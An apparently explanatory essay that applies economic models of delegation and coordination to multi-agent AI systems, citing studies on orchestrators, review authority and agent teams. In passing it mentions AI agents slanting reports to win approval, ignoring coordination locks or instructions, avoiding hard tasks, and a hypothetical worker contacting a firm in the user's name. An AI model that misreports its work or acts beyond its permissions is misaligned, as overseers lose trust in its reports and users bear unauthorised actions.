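With δ = 2, an informed head office would keep a fifth of the difference between the best local choices. Two fully informed managers who each cared only about their own customers and half of the purchasing cost would keep a third, because neither counts what his choice costs the other. If the best local choices are one unit apart, the firm loses 0.40 under the informed head office and 0.44 under the two managers. If each manager ignores the other and suits only his own customers, the loss is 2.0. In this example, the managers' selfishness adds little to the loss as long as they take each other's choices into account, and most of the damage comes from failing to do so.

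In practice nobody knows both θ₁ and θ₂ at the start, so the managers have to tell someone what they know. The business historian Alfred Chandler held that firms need a managerial hierarchy to coordinate, and that without one a large enterprise is little more than a federation of offices. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) contrast this view with the practice of Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for many years. Sloan gave his division managers almost complete authority and in 1923 set up a committee where their engineers could exchange ideas. The committee sometimes approved a new device or recommended a policy, but it mostly spread information, and Sloan saw its most important role as that of a study group.

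Alonso and colleagues explain how both views can be right. In their model, each manager knows his own division's conditions, favours its profits and slants his reports. Managers always tell head office at least as much as they tell each other, because head office cares about the whole firm and so shares more of their interests than another division does. As a result, head office in the model can be better informed about local conditions than the division managers, although it observes nothing itself.

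This advantage shrinks as coordination becomes more important. In the paving example with δ = 2, head office would let each branch's local taste count for only a fifth of the difference. A manager who expects such a compromise has reason to overstate how unusual his customers are, so head office learns less from him. When two managers deal directly with each other and badly need to match, a manager who misleads the other is likely to cause a mismatch that hurts himself, so both exaggerate less and become more willing to listen to each other.

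Alonso and colleagues conclude that decentralisation always does better than central control when the divisions are alike and their managers' interests are close enough, even if coordination is extremely important. The result also holds if one division decides before the other, and if they differ somewhat in size. In the model, the managers always talk to each other before they decide. Letting one division decide for everyone can be best when it knows more than the others, its managers are not too partisan and the need for coordination is large.

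### Firms in the Great Recession

The choice between central and local control matters more in a crisis. In the depression of 1920–21, one senior manager at the chemical company Du Pont called for a "dictator" with absolute authority over staff. Another thought that decentralising would let each business adapt to its own conditions. After months of debate and worsening results, Du Pont decentralised in September 1921.

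Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, describe this case and set out the argument in a simple model. A plant manager knows which action would be most profitable but cares about his own benefits, and head office can overrule him if early results reveal that he chose badly. The gain from central control is

P(1 − α)k − C

Here α is the probability that the manager's favourite action is also the most profitable one, k is what the firm loses when it isn't, P is the probability that head office can tell from early results what the manager chose, and C is the cost of monitoring him. A crisis may raise k, for example because local managers resist closures and redundancies, and this strengthens the case for central control. But a crisis may also make results noisier, which lowers P and strengthens the case for leaving the decision to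 the manager. If α is 0.7, k is 10 and C is 2, the firm gains 1 from central control when head office can always tell what the manager chose (P = 1) and loses 0.5 when it can tell only half the time (P = 0.5).

To find out which effect is larger, Aghion and colleagues used two surveys. For the international survey, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized manufacturing firms in ten countries, mostly in the summer of 2006. They asked how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on new products, marketing and hiring. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' finances. Of 2,351 firms with scores, 1,330 also had usable sales figures. The American survey was a Census Bureau questionnaire that provided data on about 8,800 plants.

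The researchers then compared sales during the recession. Where an industry's exports had fallen, sales at the more decentralised firms in the international survey shrank by 8.2 per cent a year, against 11.8 per cent at the more centralised ones. Where exports had not fallen, there was no significant difference. In the American data, decentralised firms had a comparable advantage of 3.5 percentage points. Decentralised firms had not grown faster before the crisis, and their advantage disappeared after about five years. Their productivity also held up better in the industries with the worst falls, so they did not protect sales simply by letting costs rise.

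These firms were not randomly assigned to be centralised or decentralised, so those that trusted their plant managers in 2006 may have had other strengths that only a crisis revealed. The researchers tested this by comparing plants within the same American firm, allowing for many other characteristics of firms and industries, and looking for a similar effect in the years before the recession. The result survived all three checks. The American scores are less reliable, because respondents in 2010 had to remember who had made decisions in 2005. Two surveys with different methods did produce nearly the same figure, which gives some reassurance.

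The evidence for the local-knowledge explanation is weaker than the evidence for the sales result. The researchers measured turbulence by how many products American plants added and dropped between two censuses. Decentralised plants did better in industries where this turnover had increased most. Once the researchers allowed for turnover, the link between falling exports and the advantage of decentralised plants weakened by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. In the international data, swings in share prices accounted for about a third of the link. Turbulence therefore seems to explain part of the link, but much of it remains unexplained. Aghion and colleagues think decentralisation would be the wrong choice in many environments.

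### What the model implies for AI agents

For an AI agent, local knowledge is mostly what is in its context. If an orchestrator and its workers run the same language model, they share what it learned in training, and a worker's extra knowledge of its town comes only from the forty pages it has read about it. The orchestrator's uncertainty, 1/12 in the brick example, is how much the right decision could vary given what the orchestrator has read. It will be large for decisions such as which local sources to trust and small for decisions such as how long each section should be. Dessein's argument implies that the orchestrator should let the worker choose the sources but set the section lengths itself.

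Hayek's problem with statistics is less severe for AI agents, because software can copy a worker's whole context into the orchestrator's, whereas a branch manager can't write down everything he knows about local builders. But twelve workers may together read far more than one context can hold, so they return condensed results instead. These can leave out the detail that matters, just as the total of 400 pallets doesn't show that some of the bricks are the wrong colour.

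The bias is the gap between what the agent's training leads it to do and what the task is for. Anthropic's early orchestrator was biased towards too much effort and started far too many workers for simple questions. The engineers' rules on the number of workers resembled the ceiling in the model, but they were instructions, which the orchestrator could fail to follow. Designers can also build limits into the surrounding system.

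Interdependence (δ in the paving example) is high when two workers' sections have to agree, for instance because both towns buy from the same supplier. Alonso and colleagues' case for decentralisation then applies only if the workers can talk to each other. Workers in Anthropic's system could not do so, so letting each decide alone would have been closer to the arrangement with a loss of 2.0 than to the one with a loss of 0.44.

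The comparison first fails over reporting. In the model, the manager exaggerates because he anticipates how head office will respond. An AI worker that starts with an empty context has no memory of being overruled last month. If its reports are always 0.1 too high, however the orchestrator uses them, the orchestrator can subtract 0.1 and lose no information. Asking the worker for a report would then be better than delegating the decision to it, the reverse of Dessein's result. But training may have taught the worker to write whatever gets approval, which could slant its reports in ways that are hard to correct. Experiments are needed to find out which case is closer to the truth.

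Subtracting the bias, or choosing the right ceiling, also requires knowing how large the bias is and in which direction it runs. A head office that sets a manager's bonus has some idea of both. The people who build a system of AI agents may not, and the bias may change with the wording of a request or the length of the context. Suppose the bias is 0 in half of all situations and 0.2 in the other half, and nobody can tell which is which. The average bias is still 0.1, but the average loss under full delegation is 0.020, twice as much as with a steady bias of 0.1. The best single ceiling falls from 0.90 to about 0.86, and the average loss with that ceiling is still about 0.015. If the bias could instead be 0.1 in either direction, the centre would need a floor at 0.1 as well as a ceiling at 0.9.

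AI agents are easier to test than managers. Engineers can run a worker agent on a thousand tasks with known answers and measure the size and direction of its errors, whereas a branch manager can't repeat the same month a thousand times. The results are reliable only for similar tasks, and a new version of the model may behave differently. Twelve worker agents running the same model also probably share the same biases, while those of twelve branch managers may partly cancel out.

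It is also easier to change who decides in an AI system than in a firm. Firms reorganise slowly, and Aghion and colleagues could study the recession because many firms entered it with a structure that no longer suited the conditions. An AI system can give a worker more discretion on one question and less on the next. Its builders can also decide what each worker reads, as head office did when it told the manager only which band demand fell in. Withholding information might make a worker's reports more honest if the worker exaggerates strategically, but otherwise it only makes them less precise.

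The remaining difference between managers and AI workers is pay. If a branch manager orders too many bricks, head office can deduct the cost of unsold stock from his bonus, which reduces b directly. To keep their model simple, Aghion and colleagues assumed that the manager does not respond to money at all. That is a strong assumption about managers but a fair description of an AI worker, whose builders have to change its instructions, training or available choices instead.

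## Handing a task to another agent and reviewing the result

A principal can't cut an AI worker's pay, so it controls the worker mostly through what it tells the worker at the start and what it does with the result. Programmers and armies both developed procedures for this long before language models existed, but they made very different assumptions about the agent receiving the task.

### The contract net protocol

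Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a way for computers on a network to hand out tasks without a central controller. The computer that hands out a task is the principal, and the one that takes it on is the contractor. Any computer can play either role, and often plays both at once for different tasks. A contractor can also split its task and hand out the parts in the same way.

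Suppose a builder orders 60 pallets of bricks for delivery by Friday, and the branch that takes the order has none in stock. It begins with an announcement to the other branches, which has four main parts:

- a brief description of the task (60 pallets of red bricks to a site on the edge of town)
- the conditions a bidder must meet (bricks in stock and a lorry with a crane)
- the information a bid must contain (distance from the site, number of pallets, earliest delivery day)
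- a deadline for bids (noon on Tuesday)

The conditions stop branches that can't do the job from replying, which saves messages. Three branches bid. A lorry carries 20 pallets, and each trip costs £3 per mile between the branch and the site.

| Bidder | Distance | Pallets available | Earliest day | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 miles | 40 | Thursday | £30 |
| East | 20 miles | 60 | Friday | £60 |
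| West | 30 miles | 80 | Wednesday | £90 |

East could do the whole job for £180 and West for £270. Smith's protocol also lets the principal choose several bidders, so it can award 40 pallets to North and 20 to East for a total of £120. The principal doesn't have to wait for the deadline. If West bid first and the principal accepted at once, the job would cost £150 more than the split, but the builder would have his answer sooner.

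Finally, each contractor sends a report with the result, and it can also send interim reports while it works. If East's lorry breaks down on Thursday evening, the principal announces the last 20 pallets again and West takes them for £90.

Smith also dealt with announcements that get no answer. The principal can ask every computer to reply immediately, stating whether it is busy, fails the conditions or has ranked the task too low. If all of them are busy, the principal should wait and try again, but if none meets the conditions, it should loosen the conditions.

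Bidders also choose which principal to bid to. In Smith's simulation of a network that tracked road traffic, the principals were computers that processed signals, and they needed sensors of different types spread across their area. Each sensor ranked the announcements by distance and bid to the nearest principal, to keep communication easy. The principal then picked a suitable set of sensors from the bids. Neither side needed the other's selection criteria.

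Bids are binding in this scheme. If North bids for two jobs and wins both, it does them in the order the awards arrived, and one customer may get his bricks late. Smith accepted this risk of delay because letting contractors refuse an award would have meant more messages. The rule works because the computers all work on the same problem. A contractor with its own interests could bid for everything and put its effort into the jobs that suited it.

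A more serious gap for our purposes is that the announcement's four parts don't include a test of the finished work. The principal can detect that a contractor has failed and give the task to another. But if North delivers bricks of the wrong colour, its final report looks the same as a report on correct work.

### Mission command

Armies have had to delegate to people whose circumstances will change before they act. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual on command describes the Army's approach, called mission command, in which subordinates decide and act as the situation requires, within their commander's intent. The reason it gives, which is close to Hayek's, is that the officer on the spot often understands best what is happening.

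The idea comes from the Prussian army, which reformed itself after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. In the method that emerged, a commander gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit, and the subordinate worked out how. He was expected to adapt to what he saw, even if that meant departing from earlier instructions. The German army adopted this method in its drill regulations in 1888.

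Under the American regulations of 1905, which the manual quotes, an order should contain everything the subordinate lacks the authority to decide alone, and nothing more. If the order will take a long time to arrive, or its author can't foresee the circumstances, it should stress the objective and leave the means open.

In the brick example, the announcement asked for 60 pallets by Friday. A mission-command order would add that the bricklayers start on Monday and will use 20 pallets a day. If a flood closes the main road, a contractor that knows the bricklayers' schedule can bring 20 pallets by the back lanes and the rest next week. One that knows only the contract might report that it can't deliver 60 pallets by Friday, and the bricklayers would stand idle.

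Mission command requires far more of the receiver than the contract net does. Smith's contractor has to understand a common language, describe its abilities accurately and do what it bid for, but it doesn't need to know what the task is for. The Army needs subordinates who are competent, share their commander's general approach and have practised making decisions alone. It tells commanders to use mission command in barracks and in training so that these habits exist before lives depend on them.

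Even so, many in the U.S. Army found mission command "confusing or insincere", because what happened differed from what should happen. General Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, admitted this in a speech reported in *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. A commander who says he trusts his subordinates but then checks every move has formally delegated the task without giving them discretion over how to do it.

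AI agents fit neither description well. They can read a statement of purpose and act on it, which Smith's computers couldn't. But a worker that starts with an empty context has never trained with its orchestrator, so anything they have in common comes from the model's training and the text of the handover.

### What the handover has to carry

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose what one AI agent should give another along with a task. The paper reports no experiments. It takes two warnings about the agent receiving the task from research on organisations.

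In aviation, an authority gradient is a gap in rank or ability that makes two people communicate badly. The senior person overestimates what the junior knows and gives too little instruction, and the junior is reluctant to object. Anthropic's early orchestrator also gave its workers too little instruction. Tomašev and colleagues expect worker agents to be slow to object too, because language models tend to follow instructions and to please whoever gives them.

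The other is the zone of indifference, the range of orders that someone carries out without thinking about them. If agents have a wide zone, an orchestrator can pass a slightly wrong request to a worker, and the worker can pass part of it to another, without either worker noticing the mistake. The paper's remedy is for agents to stop and question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. They would have to do so sparingly, because people who receive too many requests for confirmation start to approve them automatically.

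The table applies the proposal to the worker that covers the seventh town in the report on the building trade.

| Part of the handover | What the orchestrator might write | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Describe the local trade so that a supplier can decide whether to open a branch there | The worker writes a history of the town's buildings |
| Context | Another worker is covering the next town; the user already has the population figures | Two workers investigate the same supplier |
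| Permissions | Search the web and read the price database; don't contact firms or spend money | The worker asks a local firm for a quotation in the user's name |
| Test of success | Every price has a source from this year, and the section names the three largest suppliers | The worker stops when the text looks finished |

When handing over a goal, the principal should state how much discretion the worker has. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish narrow tasks with strict specifications from open-ended ones, where the worker may set its own subgoals and delegate in turn. They would also let the principal replace a worker midway, which requires the worker to save its progress in a standard form so that its successor doesn't have to start again.

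The main rule for permissions is that an agent passes on only the part of its own access that the subtask needs. An orchestrator that can edit all of a user's files might give a worker a read-only key to one folder. A mistake or an attack at the end of a long chain of delegation then can't affect everything the orchestrator has access to.

The proposal's most demanding requirement is that a principal should delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. It should keep splitting any task whose result is too subjective, costly or complex to check. Principal and worker agree on the evidence before the work begins. If the principal wants a log showing that a program passed its tests, a worker that can't produce one must decline the task. The paper's sample bid quotes a price of about $5, a time of 300 seconds and a deposit of about 50 cents. Because of the deposit, the principal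 doesn't have to assume that the bidder is honest, as it did in Smith's protocol.

The principal might inspect the result itself, pay a trusted third party to do so, or require a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly. It might also have several agents judge the result and reward those in the majority. If a worker has delegated part of its task, it checks that part and attaches a signed statement. The principal then checks the worker's own contribution and whether the worker checked the delegated part properly.

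Common software falls well short of this. Tomašev and colleagues point out that A2A, Google's protocol for exchanging tasks between agents, accepts a task as finished when the agent marks it completed. The gap in Smith's announcement remains after more than four decades.

All this checking takes effort, and the paper acknowledges that for short, routine, low-risk tasks it may take more effort than the task is worth. A harder objection is that splitting a subjective task doesn't always produce parts that anyone can check. A principal can verify each price in the section on the seventh town and whether the largest suppliers appear in it. But whether the section gives good advice about opening a branch depends on how the facts fit together, so the principal can't judge the advice by checking the parts separately. Splitting the task further would also add handoffs, each of which takes effort.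 Some of the most valuable work therefore reaches the principal with no precise test. In a firm, a manager usually reads such work and sends it back if it isn't good enough.

### Giving the manager power to demand revisions

Agachan and colleagues tested that answer with their two teams of AI agents, a hierarchical team whose manager could demand revisions and a flat team whose manager could only comment. Both teams wrote about the same 43 gaming laptops, using each laptop's specifications and at least five customer reviews. The researchers chose the agents' models at random from five, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

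The same five models then scored all the reports from 1 to 5 on utility (practical recommendations, analysis of causes and strategic depth) and clarity (structure, coherence and conciseness). A separate program checked the technical specifications.

| Average per report | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
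| Hedging words per 1,000 | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat team scored higher on both utility and clarity. The standardised difference d (the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences) was 0.42 for utility (p = 0.009) and 0.34 for clarity (p = 0.030). These effects are modest, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. On the combined score, which also includes the specifications, the flat team's report scored higher for 28 laptops and the hierarchical team's for 14, with one tie. The hierarchical team used 51.5 per cent more tokens than the flat team.

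Its reports also contained 53 per cent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", although they were not longer. To find the source of the hedging, Agachan and colleagues extracted every draft from the logs. The hierarchical writer's first drafts did not differ measurably from the flat team's reports in hedging, vocabulary or length. In the 31 runs where the writer revised its report, the second draft had about two more hedging words per 1,000 than the first. When told to do better, the writer softened its claims but did not change its analysis, and the typical revision kept 88 per cent of the previous draft.

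This comparison of drafts is the best evidence that revision caused the change, because the product, models and roles stay the same. Two other findings are weaker evidence for this. Each demand for revision was associated with a fall of 0.14 points in clarity, but managers presumably sent back the weaker drafts, and excluding the three runs with the most demands halves the fall. In the 11 runs where the manager never used its power, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

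More hedging can make a text more accurate. If a laptop has six reviews and two mention a noisy fan, "the fan may be a problem" is more accurate than "the fan is a problem". Counting hedging words can't separate honest doubt from evasion, so the case that the revisions did harm rests on the judges' scores. The judges were language models, whose shared training may have given them a common bias against cautious prose, and their exact scores agreed poorly. The utility result still holds after removing any one judge, but the clarity result loses statistical significance after removing any one of three particular judges.

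Two people also compared the reports for 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written which. One preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 cases and the other in 7 of the 19 where they had a preference, making 21 of 39 in total. This is very weak evidence that human readers would prefer the flat team's reports.

The experiment also covers only one kind of report, with one set of instructions for the manager, and 43 pairs is a small sample for effects of this size. The teams differed in more than the power to reject work, because the hierarchical manager read everything on the shared record after each step, while the flat manager read only the latest piece. I expect the narrow finding about the drafts to hold despite these limits, since it doesn't depend on judges.

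### A hierarchy that did better

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *OrgAgent*. They organised AI agents into three layers, like a company. In the first layer, a chief executive officer, a chief technology officer and a chief operating officer plan the work and choose who does it. In the second, a drafter answers the question, with a reviewer and a specialist if needed. The third puts the answer into its final form and checks the format. In the flat version, agents in nearly all the same roles discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds.

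The questions came from three public tests. MuSiQue requires the agents to combine facts from several paragraphs. Each SQuAD 2.0 question is about a single passage, which doesn't always contain the answer. In MuSR, the agents read long stories, such as murder mysteries, and must work out what happened. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | Model | Single agent | Flat | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
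| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |

The hierarchy beat the flat team with every model on MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0, and used between 46 and 79 per cent fewer tokens on all three tests. The saving seems to contradict Agachan and colleagues because the two papers mean different things by "flat". Agachan and colleagues used a short production line in which each agent worked once, while Wang and colleagues used a meeting of seven agents, which takes a lot of tokens to answer a question about one paragraph.

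The hierarchy scored higher partly because it declined more often to answer SQuAD questions that had no answer in the passage. It declined in 19 to 37 per cent of these cases under its standard policy, and the flat team in at most 3 per cent. This can't account for all of the hierarchy's advantage. With GPT-5 mini, its rate of declining was about 20 percentage points higher than the flat team's, which could add no more than about 20 points to its score even if every question were unanswerable, but its score was 35 points higher.

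The scoring may account for part of the rest. MuSiQue and SQuAD answers are scored by how much their words overlap with those of the official answer. If the official answer is two words long, a ten-word sentence containing it scores 33. A single GPT-5 mini scored 31 on a test of simple reading, which suggests that something like this happened often. If so, a hierarchy whose last layer trims the answer could gain many points without reasoning any better.

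### Does authority help when the reviewer can check?

Agachan and colleagues suggest that both results could be true because a manager with the power to demand revisions is worth having if it can verify the work, but does harm if it can only give an opinion. All the questions Wang and colleagues used have official answers, but there is no official answer against which to check strategic advice for a laptop maker.

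Their own experiment doesn't test the favourable half of this rule, because managers had almost nothing to correct. Managers could check only the list of specifications in each report, and 85 of the 86 reports had every specification right.

A small calculation shows what the rule leaves out. Let q be the share of drafts with a serious error. The reviewer sends back a faulty draft with probability s and a sound one with probability f. Revision repairs a faulty draft with probability r, which is worth g, and does damage l to a sound one. With c as the cost of the whole procedure, the average gain from giving the reviewer authority is

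q·s·r·g − (1 − q)·f·l − c

Suppose that one draft in five has a serious error, with g = 10, l = 1 and c = 0.2. A reviewer that can check the work might send back 90 per cent of faulty drafts (s = 0.9) and 5 per cent of good ones (f = 0.05). Because it can point to the error, the writer might repair 80 per cent of the faulty drafts sent back (r = 0.8). The gain is 1.20. A reviewer that can't tell good drafts from bad might send back 70 per cent of both (s = f = 0.7). With only a vague complaint to work from, the writer might repair one in ten of the faulty drafts sent back (r = 0.1). The loss is 0.62.

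The ability to check isn't enough by itself. If q is close to zero, as it was for the laptop specifications, even a perfect reviewer can only add work. The ability isn't strictly necessary either. If the vague complaint made the writer look again and repair 80 per cent of its faulty drafts, the undiscriminating reviewer would produce a gain of 0.36. People sometimes respond to criticism this way, but the writers in the laptop experiment mostly kept their text and added qualifications.

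Wang and colleagues' results only partly fit the rule. If official answers were what mattered, the hierarchy should also have won on MuSR, but it lost there with two of the three models. The rule could still hold if it depends on what the reviewer can check during the work. In SQuAD, the reviewer can look for the answer in the passage, but in a MuSR murder mystery it has to solve the case itself and may be no surer than the drafter. This seems plausible to me, but it is an after-the-fact explanation.

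On SQuAD, a stricter policy that limited interaction did almost as well with less than half the tokens, so repeated review probably wasn't the main source of the gain. The experiment also changed planning, discussion and final formatting at the same time, so it can't show what the power to demand revisions contributed.

A direct test would use tasks where first drafts contain many errors, and compare revisions that follow a failed check with revisions that a manager requests on its own judgement. Agachan and colleagues propose such a comparison and, in the meantime, recommend that an orchestrator send work back only when it fails a check, for example because a section is missing or a claim lacks support. The orchestrator would then tell the worker on the seventh town that the brick price in its second paragraph doesn't appear in the cited source, rather than that its claims sound too strong.

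## Coordinating without a manager

A manager who can't check the work may do more harm than good, which raises the question of whether agents could coordinate without one. Two branches of an organisation can settle most things by telephone, but this is harder for a larger group, partly because the number of pairs that may need to talk grows faster than the number of branches.

### Messages and shared records

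If any two of n agents may need to talk to each other, the number of possible links is

n(n − 1)/2

An orchestrator needs only one link to each worker, but agents without a manager may need a link between every pair. If each of n agents sends one message to each of the others, they send n(n − 1) messages in all.

| Agents | Possible links between equals | Messages if each tells all the others once | Entries if each writes once to a shared record |
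|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 12 | 66 | 132 | 12 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2,450 | 50 |

Agents don't necessarily use all these links. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) measured the lasting traffic in teams of AI coding agents on two tasks. In teams of eight, each agent was linked to an average of 5.47 of the other seven on a task the paper calls distributed, but to only 2.99 on a chained task. That is about 22 and 12 of the 28 possible links, respectively. As teams grew, they used a steadily smaller share of the possible links on the chained task.

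A shared record reduces the number of messages, because an agent writes an entry once and anyone can read it, but it doesn't automatically reduce the amount of reading. If fifty agents each read everybody else's entry, that is 2,450 reads in total. At 100 tokens per entry, each agent adds 4,900 tokens to its context every round. Most of the saving comes when agents read selectively, for example when the worker on the seventh town reads only the entries about neighbouring towns.

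In the 1970s, computer scientists built systems around a shared record, which they called a blackboard. A well-known early example is Hearsay-II, a speech recognition program from Carnegie Mellon University. Some of its modules dealt with sounds, others with words or grammar. Each module checked the blackboard for entries it could use and posted its own guesses there. One module might post "brick" and "brink" as possible matches for a sound, and another might then rate "brick" higher because the next word seemed to be "wall". The modules never communicated directly, so a programmer could add one without rewriting the rest. The system still had some central management, because a scheduler chose which module would run next.

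Agents can also coordinate through the work itself. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy in 1959 to describe how termites build. A termite that finds a half-built pillar adds to it, and the taller pillar prompts other termites to do the same. In the builders' merchant's yard, a low stack of bricks prompts whoever passes to reorder. A failing test similarly prompts a programmer to fix the code, and Carlini's compiler agents relied on failing tests as well as on the text files they used to claim tasks.

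Outdated traces can mislead. Ants mark a route to food with a scent that evaporates, so the trail disappears once they stop using it, but an entry in a file stays until someone removes it. If a worker claims the seventh town and then crashes, the town still looks taken, and a brick price recorded in the morning looks just as reliable in the evening. Designers can imitate evaporation by making a claim expire after, say, half an hour unless the worker renews it.

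### Cursor's twenty equal agents

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming software, first tried to run many coding agents on one project. The agents had equal rank. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor used a lock that only one agent could hold at a time. An agent had to take the lock before changing the file and release it afterwards.

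Some agents held the lock for too long or never released it, and some failed while holding it. Others tried to take a lock they already held, or changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got only as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that each task takes w minutes of work, plus h minutes during which the agent holds the lock. One agent alone finishes a task every w + h minutes. A group can't finish more than one task every h minutes, because only one agent can hold the lock at a time. However many agents there are, the group is therefore at most

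(w + h)/h

times as fast as one agent. If waiting for the lock was the only obstacle, a group that is 2.5 times as fast as one agent has members who hold the lock for 40 per cent of the time each task takes. To keep twenty agents busy, that share would have to be 5 per cent or less.

Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but the system rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it, so the slower of two competing claims failed, as in Carlini's project. Lin found this simpler and more robust than the lock. But it doesn't protect agents from stale information in the rest of the work. An agent may still be building on code it read an hour ago after another agent has replaced that code.

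Agents that share more than one resource can also block each other. Suppose the North branch has the lorry and is waiting for the crane, while East has the crane and is waiting for the lorry. Neither can proceed, which is called a deadlock. If both give up what they have and immediately try again, they may repeat this indefinitely, which is called a livelock. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that large systems of agents will suffer from both, even if each agent is safe on its own. Testing the agents one at a time won't reveal the problem.

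Even after the lock had gone, Cursor's agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making the whole program work. A claim system doesn't make anyone take an unpopular task. Similarly, each branch of the builders' merchant will answer its own telephone, but probably none will volunteer to replace the whole firm's stock system.

Cursor's solution was to separate planning from doing. Planners explored the code, created tasks and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker picked up a task, finished it and uploaded the result without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. This arrangement let hundreds of workers run at once. In one project, the agents spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive said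 that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*).

The new system was only partly centralised. Planners decided what needed doing, but workers combined their own changes. Cursor had also tried an integrator, an agent responsible for quality control and for resolving conflicts between the workers' changes. It removed the role because the integrator created more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

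Lin's account doesn't compare the two arrangements side by side. It also reports that the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the choice of model or the surrounding software, so better instructions might have made the equal agents bolder. Carlini's agents also had no planner and produced a working compiler, but they had hundreds of ready-made tests to choose from. The case for planners is probably strongest where nobody has yet divided a large goal into separate tasks.

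### Training agents to work as equals

Another approach is to train the agents to coordinate. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) did this with teams of identical copies of a small language model. The teams had no leader, no roles and no fixed order of turns. An agent could write to one teammate or to all of them, and it chose when to read the others' messages. Its messages and reasoning counted towards the same token limit.

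In one task, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the complete list in ascending order. Sorting the numbers is easy, but each agent also has to send its number, read the others' messages, avoid counting a repeated message twice, and wait until everyone has reported.

The task gets harder as the team grows. Suppose that each transfer of a number to a particular agent succeeds with probability q, independently of the rest. In a team of N agents, the chance that this agent ends up with the whole list is

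q^(N−1)

If each transfer succeeds 95 per cent of the time (q = 0.95), a given agent's chance of collecting the full list is 86 per cent in a team of four, 46 per cent in a team of sixteen and 8 per cent in a team of fifty. To give an agent in the team of fifty the same 86 per cent chance, each transfer would have to succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time. It helps that any of several agents might collect the full list, but as the team size N increases, the fall in each agent's chance eventually outweighs this.

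Training rewards the team as a whole:

R = S × (1 − 0.25u)

S is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails, and u is the share of its token allowance that it used. A team that succeeds with half its tokens gets a reward of 0.875, one that succeeds with all of them gets 0.75, and one that fails gets 0. Eight teams attempt each problem. Training then makes everything an above-average team wrote more likely in future, and everything a below-average team wrote less likely. No one has to work out which message decided the result, because habits that successful and failed teams share cancel out over many comparisons.

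Jha and colleagues also tried rewarding each agent for its own success, which undermined cooperation. Sending a number uses up some of the sender's tokens and mainly helps the receiver. Branch managers who earn bonuses only on their own sales have a similar reason not to spend an afternoon helping another branch. According to Jha and colleagues, rewarding the average of the agents' individual scores would instead encourage them to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agreed.

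Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, repeated the number task for about $50 in *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), the first part of a tutorial published in November. Four agents share one copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The teams' success rate rose from an average of 6.6 per cent over the first five of 75 training updates to 82.3 per cent over the last five, according to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the results. The tokens used per attempt fell from about 13,000 to 8,000 over the same period. The trained team also solved 26 of 32 problems it had not trained on.

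Repeated attempts were a poor substitute for training. An untrained team given eight tries at each problem solved 37.5 per cent of them, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. That is roughly the 42 per cent expected by chance from eight independent attempts, each with a 6.6 per cent chance of success. The trained team solved more than twice as many problems in one attempt with a thirteenth of the tokens, though this does not include the resources used to train it.

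The experiment shows that training improved a team, but it doesn't show that the job required a team. A single agent with all four numbers could sort them without sending any messages. The task rules this out by giving each agent only one number, and the results include no comparison with a single agent on the team's budget. *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Hugging Face plans to compare the two on equal budgets later in the series, using tasks that one agent can do alone.

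Jha and colleagues' second task comes closer to such a comparison. Each agent searches its own copy of a branching maze for the exit, which in the larger version is one of 27 dead-end rooms. Trained teams of communicating agents repeated nearly 50 per cent less work and beat the same number of independent agents by up to 9.4 percentage points. The independent agents had the same training budget and the same token allowance per agent.

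Suppose that each of four agents can afford to check seven of the 27 rooms. If they all search in the same order, they check the same seven rooms and find the exit 26 per cent of the time. If each picks seven rooms at random, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (20/27)⁴

or about 70 per cent. If they divide the rooms among themselves, they are certain to find it. In this example, most of the gain comes from not searching in the same order, which takes no communication.

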